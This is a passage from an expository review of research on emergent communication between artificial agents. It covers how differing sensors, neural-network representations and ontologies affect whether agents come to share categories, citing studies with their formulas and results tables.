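### Sensors that differ or fail

Agents can also differ in which properties they detect at all. In *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* (2024), Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues tested populations of ten agents that played a million guessing games. In the main dataset, each scene showed three to ten geometric objects. An agent with a full set of sensors took 20 measurements of each object, including its size, colour and position.

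These agents stored a category as a typical value $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for each sensor, with a weight $\omega_i$ for how much that sensor matters. An object with readings $x_i$ matches the category to the degree

$$sim(c,x)=\sum_{i}\frac{\omega_i}{\sum_k \omega_k}\;e^{-\left|x_i-\mu_i\right|/\sigma_i}$$

The agents adjusted all three numbers as they played. In another dataset, of wines, one agent's word "zapose" came to depend only on residual sugar, with a typical value of about 12 grams per litre.

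Besides communicative success, the researchers measured how often the listener would have chosen the same word as the speaker. This measure is close to conventionality, although each agent judges the scene through its own sensors.

| Condition | Success | Same word |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 sensors | 99.65% | 93.86% |
| The same 10 sensors for everyone | 99.60% | 92.82% |
| A random 10 sensors for each agent | 85.55% | 59.00% |
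| All 20 sensors, then 10 fail in each agent | 89.95% | 66.61% |
| Large fixed calibration errors | 99.61% | 93.73% |
| Large errors that change every game | 87.04% | 46.58% |

Having only ten sensors did almost no harm when all agents had the same ten. When each agent had its own random selection, two agents shared only about five sensors on average, and communicative success fell by 14 percentage points and agreement on words by 34. Agents apparently favoured words that suited their own sensors but still understood many of the words that others preferred.

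The last two rows help to explain the robots' trouble with separate cameras. A fixed calibration error did no damage, because each agent learned its categories from its own readings and the error was always the same. If one agent's sensor reads 0.3 too high, its category for "small" simply sits 0.3 higher. An error that changes from game to game leaves nothing stable to learn, and the difference between two wandering robots' views is of this kind. (Even so, the changing errors shifted all the objects in a scene together, which kept the differences between them intact and may be why success stayed at 87%.)

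Fixed errors in perception also make it harder to measure whether agents share categories. The agents' categories for "small" lie at different places on their private scales, so category variance would be high even though the agents pick out the same objects. When agents have different sensors, we have to compare which things fall into each category, not where the category lies in each agent's perceptual space.

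The agents in the fourth row lost half their sensors after 500,000 games. They ended up with higher success and agreement than agents that had never had more than ten sensors. A vocabulary that agents develop while they perceive the same things apparently remains useful after their senses diverge. Botoko Ekila and colleagues also report this benefit when agents lose a single sensor, but success was no higher in that case (98.31% against 98.47%).

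### Networks that see or hear differently

Neural networks can process the same image differently. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) had seven existing vision networks play a referential game. They froze the networks and trained only small added layers that produced or interpreted messages. Pairs of different networks succeeded in 95.3% of games with short messages and 99.2% with longer ones, about as often as pairs of the same network. All seven could also learn one common code.

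These networks had advantages that the robots lacked. Their messages were lists of continuous numbers, and the training procedure used the receiver's error to calculate how to adjust the sender. Six of the seven had also been trained beforehand on the same collection of photographs, ImageNet.

In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, Pitzer and Mihai (2026) paired a sender that heard sounds with a receiver that saw images. With 50-bit messages, this pair reached 85% accuracy, compared with 87% for a pair in which both agents heard sounds. With 5-bit messages, the mixed pair reached only 70%, while the sound-only pair still reached 87%. When the researchers then gave the mixed pair's sender a new partner that heard sounds, accuracy fell to 9.2%, no better than guessing, and recovered to 75.4% after 15 rounds of further training. The drop may have little to do with perception, since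 two separately trained pairs could invent incompatible codes even if all the agents had the same senses.

Agents seem to share more when their perception is more alike. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, compared three pairs of agents whose frozen vision networks had representational similarity scores of 1, 0.417 and 0.074. The agents received no reward for success. Measured the same way, the similarity of their messages was 0.937, 0.872 and 0.673, respectively. The least similar pair shared fewer and vaguer messages, which also reflected one agent's perception more than the other's. This trend rests on only three pairs, so it may not hold generally. In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), agents with different bodily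 signals came to agree more on symbols while their internal representations changed little.

### How much agreement comes without talk?

If differences in perception make categories harder to share, agents that perceive alike might share many of them without communicating. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) tested agents that all processed images with the same frozen network. Each agent learned invented words such as "slithy" and "vorpal" from its own set of labelled pictures. Only some populations then received feedback on which word the group favoured.

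All agents chose the same word for 93.3% of the test images without feedback and 97.8% with it. But feedback barely changed how the agents represented the words. Each agent stored a word as the average of its example images, and feedback reduced the distance between different agents' averages by only about 0.0015, on a scale where unrelated images are about 0.9 apart. Vera then gave each agent a small adjustable layer through which feedback could have brought the representations closer together. Agents that received random feedback ended up closer together than those that received real feedback.

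This is weak evidence that communication adds little. It comes from a single-author preprint, and agreement without feedback was so high that feedback had little room to improve it. Vera also taught all the agents the same meanings, which helped them agree. The image network was frozen, so talking could not have changed how the agents saw the pictures.

The colour study shows how much these conditions matter. Its agents that learned alone also had identical colour perception, yet they developed very different categories. They had no labels, and the randomly drawn colour chips did not fall into natural groups as pictures of frogs, horses and ships do. Even with colours taken from photographs, similar senses and a common world removed only part of the difference.

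Another of Vera's experiments suggests that common perception favours categories that match how things look. A single agent had to choose among three words after seeing five examples of each. It was right 94% of the time when a word covered one natural kind, and 85% when it covered two similar-looking kinds. When the two kinds looked very different, accuracy dropped to 53%, where guessing would give 33%. In a follow-up with 100 pairs of kinds, visual similarity predicted how well agents learned a word, and closeness in meaning did not improve the prediction. Vera proposes testing feedback on harder categories, where agents do not already agree.

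### Do separately trained networks grow alike?

Vera's agents had the same image network by design, but networks trained by different people on different data might also come to perceive alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that capable networks are converging on a common statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that what we perceive is a shadow of an ideal reality.

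To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues find the *k* items that each one places closest to a given item *i*. They call these sets of neighbours $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ and calculate how far they overlap, averaged over all *n* items:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)\right|}{k}$$

Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more alike on this measure. Better language models were also more similar to vision models when the two were compared on pictures and their captions. Huh and colleagues suggest that the more tasks a model has to solve, the fewer representations work for all of them.

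Vision models trained on captioned pictures were more similar to language models than other vision models were, and they lost some of this similarity after further training to classify images. This is some evidence that language contributes to the similarity.

The evidence since then is divided. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. In the most detailed challenge, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity measures are biased towards large models. Wide networks can score as similar even when their representations are unrelated. Deep networks have more layers to compare, so the best match, which researchers usually report, is more likely to be high by chance.

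Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items in one network, so that its red chip might line up with the other's blue one, and recalculating the score many times. This shows how high a score can get by chance. With a chance threshold of τ and a maximum score of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{cal}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 therefore becomes about 0.17. After this correction, measures of overall structure showed no systematic rise with model size. The correlation between one such measure, linear CKA, and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for overlap among neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks become more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how close they place them. They say this refines the original hypothesis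 rather than refuting it. A reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), shows that the correction can remove the trend in overall structure when it is applied to the best match among many layers, so whether that trend is real remains open.

Some of the similarity may also come from the networks' design and training data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models had a higher similarity score (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so their common design must account for much of the similarity. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models. Three reliably grouped words on the same topic, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms. This looks more like the effect of words often appearing together in training texts than of a common grasp of meaning.

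Even strong convergence would not replace communication. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different sensors can limit convergence, since touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour. Networks that agree on which items are neighbours can also still draw category boundaries in different places, as can networks with a perfect representational similarity score.

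## Can agents succeed while their categories differ?

The toy robots with different colour boundaries never misunderstood each other, but their scenes contained only colours to which both gave the same name. Suppose the scenes can now include any hue from 0 to 1. Agent A divides this range at 0.5 and agent B at 0.6, and both again call the lower part "bado" and the upper part "kimu". In each game they see two hues, one drawn at random from each side of A's boundary, and A names one of them.

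B's categories separate the two hues unless the upper one lies between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens in a fifth of the games. Both hues then fall into B's lower category, so the word doesn't tell B which one A means. If B guesses in these games, it is right half the time, and the success rate is

$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0.5=0.9$$

Every failure involves a hue between 0.5 and 0.6. When A points to the target afterwards, B can learn that A calls such hues "kimu", so B has a reason to lower its boundary.

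Now suppose B picks the better match to the word, the lower hue for "bado" and the higher one for "kimu". Success is then 100%, so feedback gives neither agent a reason to move its boundary. Success would still be 100% if B's boundary were at 0.9, far from A's.

Each agent's categories and the scenes are the same in both versions, and only B's way of choosing differs. We can therefore infer little from a success rate about how similar two agents' categories are unless we also know how the hearer chooses.

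The hearers in Steels and Belpaeme's colour study also picked the best match, but they judged it by distance from a category's centre. This puts slight pressure on agents to align their categories. If B's categories are centred at 0.3 and 0.8, B picks the wrong hue when A says "bado" for 0.05 and the other hue is 0.52, because 0.52 is closer to 0.3 than 0.05 is. Such mistakes occur in 1% of games. In the colour study, the speaker's pointing pushed agents more strongly towards agreement.

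### Which situations expose a difference?

A and B would discover their difference if they had to sort hues into "bado" and "kimu" one at a time, because they would disagree about a tenth of them. They could also miscommunicate if A described a hue that B couldn't see or, as with the toy robots, if B became the speaker.

David Lewis's signalling game, from his book *Convention* (1969), shows why agents can succeed with many different signalling rules. A sender observes the state of the world *t* and sends a signal according to a rule *s*. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act according to a rule *r*. Both gain if the act *r*(*s*(*t*)) is right for the state, and neither gains otherwise. With *n* states, *n* signals and a different right act for each state, *n*! pairs of rules always succeed, which means two pairs for two states and six for three. These pairs all work equally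 well, so which signal stands for which state is a matter of convention.

The payoff also depends only on which act follows which state, not on how the agents choose the act. In the hue game, the only states that matter are "the target is the lower hue" and "the target is the higher hue". Boundaries at 0.6 and 0.9 lead B to the same act in each state, so B earns the same payoff with either boundary, however many of these games the agents play. Only a new kind of state, such as a single hue that B must classify, can make the payoffs differ.

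W. V. Quine described a deeper version of the problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, so pointing at one means pointing at all of them. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate "the same". Quine argued that the linguist could always adjust that translation so that the answer fits any of these meanings.

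The two agents' disagreement is milder, because a single hue at 0.55 is enough to reveal it. The double meaning of "babodo" in the Talking Heads experiment and the mismatches in the ball-watching robots' game log were milder too, because an unusual scene would have exposed them. How often such scenes occur, and what the agents change when they do, is what matters for agents like these.

### Sharing words for private categories

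Such scenes occur regularly in the category game, and the agents respond by changing their words. Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto introduced the game in *Cultural route to the emergence of linguistic categories*. The agents perceive a single scale from 0 to 1, which could stand for hue. Each agent starts with one unnamed category covering the whole scale.

The objects in a scene always lie further apart than $d_{min}$, the smallest difference an agent can perceive. (In a later version, *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* sets this limit to match human colour vision and compares the results with human colour terms.) A game has five steps:

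1. Two randomly chosen agents see the same scene of two or more objects, and the speaker picks one as the topic.
2. If another object lies in the same category as the topic, the speaker splits the category halfway between the two. Both halves keep the old words, and each also gets a new one.
3. The speaker says the word that last succeeded for the topic's category or, if none has, the newest one.
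4. The hearer points to an object in a category that it links to this word. If several objects qualify, it picks one at random.
5. After a success, both agents delete all other words for the topic's category. After a failure, the speaker points to the topic, and the hearer adds the word to the category in which it sees the topic.

Splitting leaves each agent with between $1/d_{min}$ and $2/d_{min}$ narrow *perceptual categories*, which is 100 to 200 if $d_{min}$ is 0.01. The agents at first invent many words for each category, and successful communication then eliminates words until each category has one.

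After that, words start to spread to neighbouring categories. Suppose the speaker uses "blue" for hues from 0.40 to 0.52. The hearer's "blue" ends at 0.50, and its next category, "green", runs from 0.50 to 0.60. If the topic is at 0.51, the speaker says "blue" and the hearer doesn't understand, because it sees no object it would call "blue". The speaker points to the topic, and the hearer adds "blue" to its "green" category. If another topic falls between 0.50 and 0.52, "blue" succeeds and the hearer deletes "green". The hearer now uses "blue" for everything from 0.40 to 0.60, although it still has a perceptual boundary at 0.50.

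Puglisi and colleagues call this "word contagion". It often fails, because a topic at 0.57 that both agents call "green" makes the hearer delete "blue" again. The narrower the gap between two agents' boundaries, the less often a topic falls into it, so words rarely spread across boundaries that almost coincide.

Neighbouring perceptual categories that share a word make up one *linguistic category*. The number of linguistic categories falls to a small value that hardly depends on how finely the agents perceive. Only a single linguistic category is stable, but the agents keep several for a very long time.

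To compare two agents *i* and *j*, the researchers draw both sets of boundaries on the same scale, which cuts it into smaller pieces. With *l* for the width of a category or piece, the overlap is

$$o_{ij}=\frac{2\sum_{pieces} l^2}{\sum_{c\in i} l_c^2+\sum_{c\in j} l_c^2}$$

The overlap is 1 when the boundaries are identical. For agents A and B, the pieces have widths of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the overlap is 0.84/1.02, or about 0.82.

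In populations of 100 agents, communicative success always rose above 80%, and usually above 90%, after about 500 games per agent. Perceptual categories overlapped by only 60–70%, while linguistic categories overlapped by more than 90%.

A rough comparison suggests that the perceptual figure is hardly better than chance. Two sets of many equally wide categories, with one shifted at random against the other, would overlap by two thirds on average, and sets with boundaries placed at random would overlap by about half. The agents' linguistic categories were clearly better aligned than chance.

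This gap exists partly because, under the rules, feedback on success deletes words but never moves or removes a boundary, so misaligned boundaries are permanent. *Cultural Evolution of Categorization* (2018) makes the related criticism that the small number of linguistic categories is probably an artifact, because agents can eliminate words but not perceptual categories. In the colour study, by contrast, feedback changed categories as well as words. Whether success aligns perceptual categories therefore depends partly on whether the designers let feedback change them.

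Whether these agents share categories also depends on the kind of category. They mostly don't share perceptual categories, which are the distinctions each agent can make, but they largely share linguistic categories, which group whatever they call by one name. Puglisi and colleagues say that individuals form perceptual categories by themselves, and that interaction produces and aligns the linguistic ones.

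### Agents that revise their ontologies

Some agents have explicit ontologies, in which each class has a written definition and a place in a hierarchy. Researchers can therefore check whether two agents that agree do so for the same reasons.

*Knowledge Improvement and Diversity under Interaction-Driven Adaptation of Learned Ontologies* (Bourahla, Atencia and Euzenat, 2021) studied agents that had to decide what to do with objects, such as hunt them or leave them alone. Each object has three to five yes-or-no properties. An agent first sees a sample of objects with the correct decisions and learns a decision tree, which tests one property at a time until it reaches a decision. It then turns the tree into an ontology, with a class for every branch.

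In one example, agent *a* has learned from a rock, a tiger and a rabbit that it should hunt things that can move and have no sharp nails, and leave everything else. Agent *b* has seen only a rabbit and a tree and hunts anything with eyes. Both would leave a rock alone, so an interaction about the rock succeeds. But *a* would leave a lion alone and *b* would hunt it, so an interaction about the lion fails.

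The agent that did worse on a recent test of its decisions then has to adapt. Suppose this is *b*. It asks *a* for the definition of the class in which *a* put the lion, "can move and has sharp nails". It then splits its own class "has eyes" in two. From now on, it leaves things that have eyes, can move and have sharp nails, and hunts everything else with eyes. In general, the losing agent *l* replaces its class $C_l$ with

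$$C_l^1 \equiv C_l\sqcap C_w \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_l^2\equiv C_l\sqcap\neg C_w$$

where $C_w$ is the other agent's class, ⊓ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The agent adopts the other's decision for the first new class and keeps its old decision for the second. If no objects would fall into the second class, it doesn't create one.

These agents learn from more than communicative success. They also exchange definitions, and test results from the environment determine which agent adapts. Success is also defined differently here. The agents succeed when both make the same decision, even if it is wrong.

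To measure how different two ontologies are, Bourahla and colleagues count the classes with equivalent definitions, *eq*, and compare this with the size of the larger ontology:

$$\delta(O_a,O_b)=1-\frac{eq(O_a,O_b)}{\max(|O_a|,|O_b|)}$$

The study ran 5,400 simulations of 40,000 interactions each, with 2 to 40 agents. The table shows the averages by number of properties. The success rate counts all interactions, including the early failures.

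| Properties | Final success rate | Accuracy, start to end | Ontology distance, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.43 to 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.56 to 0.78 | 0.61 to 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.56 to 0.79 | 0.77 to 0.60 |

Average accuracy across all runs rose from 0.56 to 0.79, although it fell in 3.5% of runs, mostly in very small populations where correct but rare knowledge could be lost. In 90.78% of runs, the agents did not end up with the same ontologies. Ontologies could differ more when there were more properties, because agents could reach the same decision in more ways.

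Bourahla and colleagues give an example of two different ontologies that lead to the same decision for every possible object. Objects differ in three properties, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. Both agents choose decision $D_1$ for the one object that has only $p_1$, and $D_2$ for the other seven. Agent *a* checks $p_2$ first, while agent *b* checks $p_1$ first. One ontology has five classes and the other has seven, but they have only two equivalent classes in common, the class of everything and the class of that one object. The distance between the ontologies is therefore 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71.

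Unlike A and B, who would classify a hue at 0.55 differently, these two agents agree about every object they could meet. They share all their categories if we count only the classes "objects for $D_1$" and "objects for $D_2$", but the ontology distance also counts the intermediate classes an agent uses to reach a decision. The 90.78% therefore shows that agents rarely come to share a whole ontology, though they may still agree about which objects to hunt.

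### Sharing only what a conversation needs

Bourahla and colleagues' agents change their own classes to reach agreement, whereas agents in ANEMONE keep theirs and learn only enough about each other's to understand each other's messages. Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues tested ANEMONE in *Ontology negotiation in heterogeneous multi-agent systems* (2007) with four agents that exchanged news articles. Each agent used the topics of a different provider (the BBC, Moreover, Reuters or Yahoo).

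The agents start with no topics in common except "article", which covers everything. They communicate in three layers and move down a layer only when they have to:

1. In normal communication, the speaker labels an article with a topic. If the hearer knows the topic, it files the article under the closest topic of its own.
2. If the hearer doesn't know the topic, the speaker defines it by its relations to topics they already share, for instance as a subtopic of "sports".
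3. If the definition isn't enough, the speaker sends examples of articles that belong to the topic and articles that don't. The hearer runs its own text classifiers on them to work out how the new topic relates to its own.

Van Diggelen and colleagues require communication to be *sound* and *lossless*. It is sound if everything in the speaker's topic also belongs to the topic the hearer files it under, and lossless if the hearer has no narrower topic that would also have been correct. Two agents can meet both conditions without having the same topic.

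Yahoo's agent has a topic for the American basketball league NBA, but when it sends an NBA article to Reuters' agent, it labels the article "sports". Reuters has only one sports topic, so this label is enough and its agent doesn't need to learn the NBA concept. Moreover's agent has a topic for basketball, so it asks for something more specific than "sports". Yahoo's agent replies "NBA", and because Moreover's agent has no entry for that word, the agents go through the lower layers. Moreover's classifier classifies all of Yahoo's NBA examples as basketball, so its agent records NBA as a kind of basketball and files the article there.

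Agents need examples because definitions that only relate concepts to each other can't settle which things those concepts apply to. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate this with an ontology for the numbers 1 and 2 whose only rule is that "even" and "odd" don't overlap. An agent that took 1 to be even and 2 to be odd would satisfy this ontology too, and adding statements about how the two concepts relate wouldn't exclude that interpretation. Agents also need some way to connect concepts with things, and here the text classifiers do this.

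The classifiers can introduce errors that the agents don't notice. A hearer uses two rates to compare a new topic with each of its own topics. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive examples that its classifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of negative examples that its classifier rejects. In the news test, the hearer treated two topics as equivalent if both rates were at least 0.75, and as entirely separate if the TPR was 0.4 or lower.

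When Yahoo's agent taught "sports" to Moreover's agent, the true positive rate (TPR) was 0.27 for tennis and 0.03 for boxing. Both were below the required 0.40, so Moreover's agent concluded that neither belonged to sports, replied "OK", and the conversation counted as complete. This threshold is bound to misjudge some narrow topics, because even a perfect tennis classifier would accept only the tennis articles among the sports examples. If fewer than 40% of the examples were about tennis, the agent would conclude that tennis isn't a sport.

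Van Diggelen and colleagues say that these two conclusions seem wrong, but add that the one about tennis would be right if Yahoo's sports section carried no tennis news. They prove that an "OK" guarantees lossless communication, but the proof assumes that the agents have correctly identified how their topics relate. Their test demonstrates the protocol in one series of nine conversations and does not measure how often such mistakes happen.

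### Is partial sharing enough?

Many tasks don't require agents to categorize things the same way. Bourahla and colleagues mention a seller who considers a tomato a vegetable and a buyer who considers it a fruit. They can still agree on a price. But two agents that have to collect all the fruit together would need to agree on whether a tomato is a fruit.

Full sharing also has drawbacks, and it isn't always possible. An ontology usually suits its owner's task, so Yahoo would gain little by dropping its NBA topic just because Reuters doesn't have one. Kondylidis (2022), in *Using Referential Language Games for Task-oriented Ontology Alignment*, considers organisations that want to query each other's data but must keep their schemas private, and explores whether agents could use referential games instead of sharing schemas.

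A stronger claim is that differences are useful in themselves. *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* (2025) offers some evidence for this. In its simulated emergencies, teams of language-model agents that partly disagreed covered more of the needs, such as rescuing casualties and delivering supplies. But these agents differed in their roles and plans, which is not the same as having different categories.

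For ontologies, the evidence is thinner. In *À quoi sert la spécialisation en évolution culturelle de la connaissance?*, Kalaitzakis and Euzenat (2023) expected that agents with fewer tasks would be more accurate at their best one, but their simulations did not confirm this. A report on Euzenat's research team by Inria (2024), the French computer science institute, describes a trade-off between specialising and learning to agree for agents with limited memory. The team also wanted to know whether diverse knowledge helps a population cope with disruption, but Inria says that definitive evidence of this "remains to be established".

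The main objection to partial sharing is that hidden differences can surface when circumstances change. This could happen to the two agents that always made the same decisions for different reasons. Suppose the right decision for an object with $p_2$ and $p_3$ but not $p_1$ changes from $D_2$ to $D_1$. Agent *a* had put this object in the class "has $p_2$", and agent *b* had put it in "lacks $p_1$". If each agent now switches its whole class to $D_1$, they will disagree about four of the eight possible objects, although both learned from the same event.

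In ANEMONE, a failure to understand is relatively harmless because it starts a repair, but a wrong "OK" does not start one. If Yahoo's agent later sends a tennis report under "sports", Moreover's agent will infer that it is not about tennis, and neither agent will be able to tell from the exchange that something is wrong.

Agreement can also preserve shared errors. In their next study, *Knowledge Transmission and Improvement Across Generations do Not Need Strong Selection*, Bourahla, Atencia and Euzenat (2022) note that agents stop revising their ontologies once they always agree, even if some of their decisions are wrong. The researchers therefore added new agents, which learned imperfectly from their parents or started with random ontologies, and so caused new disagreements. In populations of 40, a single generation reached an average accuracy of 0.81 to 0.86 after 200,000 interactions,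 depending on how the agents acquired their first ontologies. When a new generation replaced half the population about every 20,000 interactions, accuracy reached 0.86 to 0.95. When half was replaced every 5,000 interactions, good knowledge had too little time to spread, and accuracy was only 0.63 to 0.82.

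## What do neural networks trained only on success come to share?

Two networks that learn to play a referential game with photographs come to represent the similarities among those photographs in almost the same way. This agreement may have little to do with what the photographs show. In one experiment, networks trained on photographs of animals and objects also succeeded at the game when given random noise instead.

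### How a reward reaches the speaker

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, set the pattern for many of these experiments. Their speaker and listener networks received the same two photographs of different concepts, such as a cat and an apple. The speaker's input also identified one photograph as the target. The speaker sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the listener then chose a photograph. Both networks learned only from a reward of 1 if the listener chose the target and 0 if it didn't.

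The agents received each photograph as a list of 1,000 or 4,096 numbers, produced by an existing vision network trained to recognise objects. Each agent learned its own way of compressing this list into 50 numbers, its representation of the photograph. The speaker used its representations to score every symbol, and the listener scored each photograph by how well it matched the speaker's symbol. Each agent turned its scores into probabilities and made a random choice using those probabilities.

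Training a network usually means calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error. The speaker's choice blocks this calculation, because it sends either one symbol or another, with nothing in between. The *Reinforce* rule avoids the problem by adjusting the probability of the choice:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s\mid x)$$

Here θ stands for the speaker's weights, *x* for what it sees, *s* for the symbol it sent, $\pi_\theta(s\mid x)$ for the probability it gave that symbol, *R* for the reward and η for the step size. Suppose a speaker has two symbols, gives one a probability of 0.6, sends it and receives a reward. Applying the rule directly to the two scores with a step size of 0.5 raises that symbol's probability to 0.69. The other symbol's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.31 because probabilities must add up to 1, so these networks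 have a form of lateral inhibition built in. This basic rule changes nothing after a failure.

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, used another common method, the Gumbel-Softmax. During training, their speaker sends a blend of all its symbols, in which symbol *i* has the weight

$$m_i=\frac{\exp\left((v_i+g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((v_j+g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

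where $v_i$ is the symbol's score, $g_i$ is random noise, and a low τ brings the blend close to a single symbol. A small change in a score now changes the message slightly, so the training procedure can trace the listener's error back into the speaker. In tests, the speaker sends one symbol. This feedback is richer than a reward. It includes the right answer, and each adjustment to the speaker depends on the listener's internal weights, which no agent in Steels's scheme could inspect.

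### Did the symbols name concepts?

Lazaridou and colleagues hoped the symbols would come to stand for general concepts. The networks succeeded in 99–100% of test games. To find out what the symbols meant, the researchers grouped the 463 concepts by the symbol the speaker used most often for each. They then measured *purity*, the share of concepts that belong to the most common category in their group, using 20 categories such as "mammal" and "weapon". Purity was between 19% and 46%, which was 15 to 27 percentage points above chance. The researchers took this as a sign that the symbols captured general properties of the objects.

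Another of their results suggests otherwise. One type of speaker used only two symbols and still succeeded 99% of the time. The researchers interpreted the symbols as roughly dividing living from non-living things, but that division could not produce such a high success rate. If the symbol depended only on the target, the target and the other photograph would fall on the same side of the division in at least half the games. The listener would then have to guess, so success could not exceed 75%. The speaker must have compared the two photographs, as someone might describe one of two hues as "the lower one" or "the higher one".

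The researchers also tried a game in which the speaker and the listener saw different photographs of the same two concepts. If the target was a dog, the speaker might see a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston terrier, so they could not rely on the details of a shared picture. With comparable networks, purity rose from 41% to 45% with a vocabulary of 100 symbols and from 32% to 37% with 10. But the margin over chance fell by two points with 100 symbols and rose by two with 10, so this is hardly evidence that the symbols came closer to naming concepts.

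### Aligned with each other, not with the pictures

Bouchacourt and Baroni rebuilt both games and examined the networks' representations. For each game, they trained 100 pairs of agents from different random starting points and counted a pair as successful if it was right at least 80% of the time (guessing would give 50%). They then calculated the representational similarity score between the two agents, and between each agent and the input (the lists of numbers from the vision network).

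| Game | Outcome | Pairs | Speaker and listener | Speaker and input | Listener and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | Success | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs | Failure | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs | Success | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs | Failure | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The researchers expected successful agents to develop converging representations, and the score of 0.98 fits this. Pairs that failed at the same game scored only 0.39, but there were just four of them.

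The score of 0.33 was surprisingly low, because the vision network had learned to tell concepts apart and the agents could have succeeded by keeping its similarities. Bouchacourt and Baroni also found that photographs of the same concept became less similar in the speaker. On a standardised scale, their average similarity fell from 1.94 in the input to 0.57 in the speaker. Two photographs of avocados went from 0.82 to −0.27, while a photograph of a cabin in a field and one of a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. These results count against a harmless explanation of the low score, in which agents that never have to tell one dog from another stop distinguishing dogs, because that would have made photographs of the same concept more similar.

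In the game with different photographs, even the failing pairs reached an alignment of 0.74, only 0.16 below the successful pairs. High alignment is therefore not enough for success, and most of it may not come from success. The two networks have similar designs, start out in similar ways and see the same concepts, and their alignment is above zero even before training. Some failing pairs may also have done better than chance without reaching 80%.

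Showing the agents different photographs brought them slightly closer to concepts. Their scores with the input were about 0.4, and similarity within a concept fell less, to 1.07. Similarity within broader classes, such as furniture, rose from 0.61 to 0.75, but fell to 0.30 in the other game.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents trained on the same photographs succeeded in 95% of these games. Agents trained on different photographs succeeded in 87%, more than the 83% they achieved on new photographs in their own game. The agents had therefore learned rules that work even on images without objects.

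That rule was probably a comparison between the two inputs. When the researchers swapped the target and the distractor in a pair of noise inputs, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of cases. A speaker that described only the target would also change its symbol often if it used many symbols. But the researchers report the same patterns with vocabularies as small as two symbols, and a speaker with so few would have to compare the inputs to succeed so often. A symbol for "more of this than the other one" does not mark out a region of perceptual space, so it doesn't name a category. Harnad had objected that the colour game, too, required only relative judgements.

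Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents extracted no information about concepts. The noise test alone can't establish this, because a rule that works on noise might still respond to objects in images that contain them. The avocados and the telephone make their conclusion more plausible.

### Do the findings hold for newer networks?

Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* with DINOv2, a more recent vision network. Their speaker learned through Reinforce and sent short messages instead of a single symbol, while the listener learned from the right answer. Again, the agents' representations grew more alike and less like the input. This happened with all 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length, and with two other vision networks, CLIP and ResNet. The agents could also communicate about noise.

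To stop the drift, the researchers added a penalty to the training objective:

$$L_{RSA}=(1-\rho_{SL})+(1-\rho_{SI})+(1-\rho_{LI})$$

Each ρ is a representational similarity score, with *S* for the speaker, *L* for the listener and *I* for the input. With the penalty, all three scores stayed high, and the agents succeeded as often as before. Agents can therefore succeed with or without drift, and a reward for success favors neither. The penalty also uses more than feedback on success, because it directly compares the agents' internal representations.

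The penalty did not turn the messages into descriptions of concepts. The agents still did better than chance on noise, and they did no better than before on Winoground, a set of difficult image pairs such as a tree smashed into a car and a car smashed into a tree. Evidently, agents can preserve the similarities between inputs in their representations without using them in their messages.

A newer study, *EmCom-Diffusion* (Omoto and Taniguchi, 2026), tests the messages themselves. It trained a speaker to describe photographs in eight symbols so that a listener could pick the target from 128 candidates. It then trained an image generator to redraw each photograph from its message. The average similarity between the redrawn image and the original was 0.247, compared with 0.022 for random symbols and 0.438 for captions written by people. These scores came from DINOv2, which the speaker also used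 to process the photographs. That may have favoured the speaker's messages, but scoring with CLIP produced the same ranking.

An outsider could recover visual information from these messages, but it is unclear from the test whether this information concerned objects, layout or texture. Omoto and Taniguchi cite the earlier findings of drift without challenging them, and they did not compare the agents' representations. The drift has therefore held up in newer networks, but messages trained on success can still carry information about the picture. Mahaut and colleagues also found some evidence that the common code of their pre-trained networks captured high-level features of objects.

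### Why success doesn't require concepts

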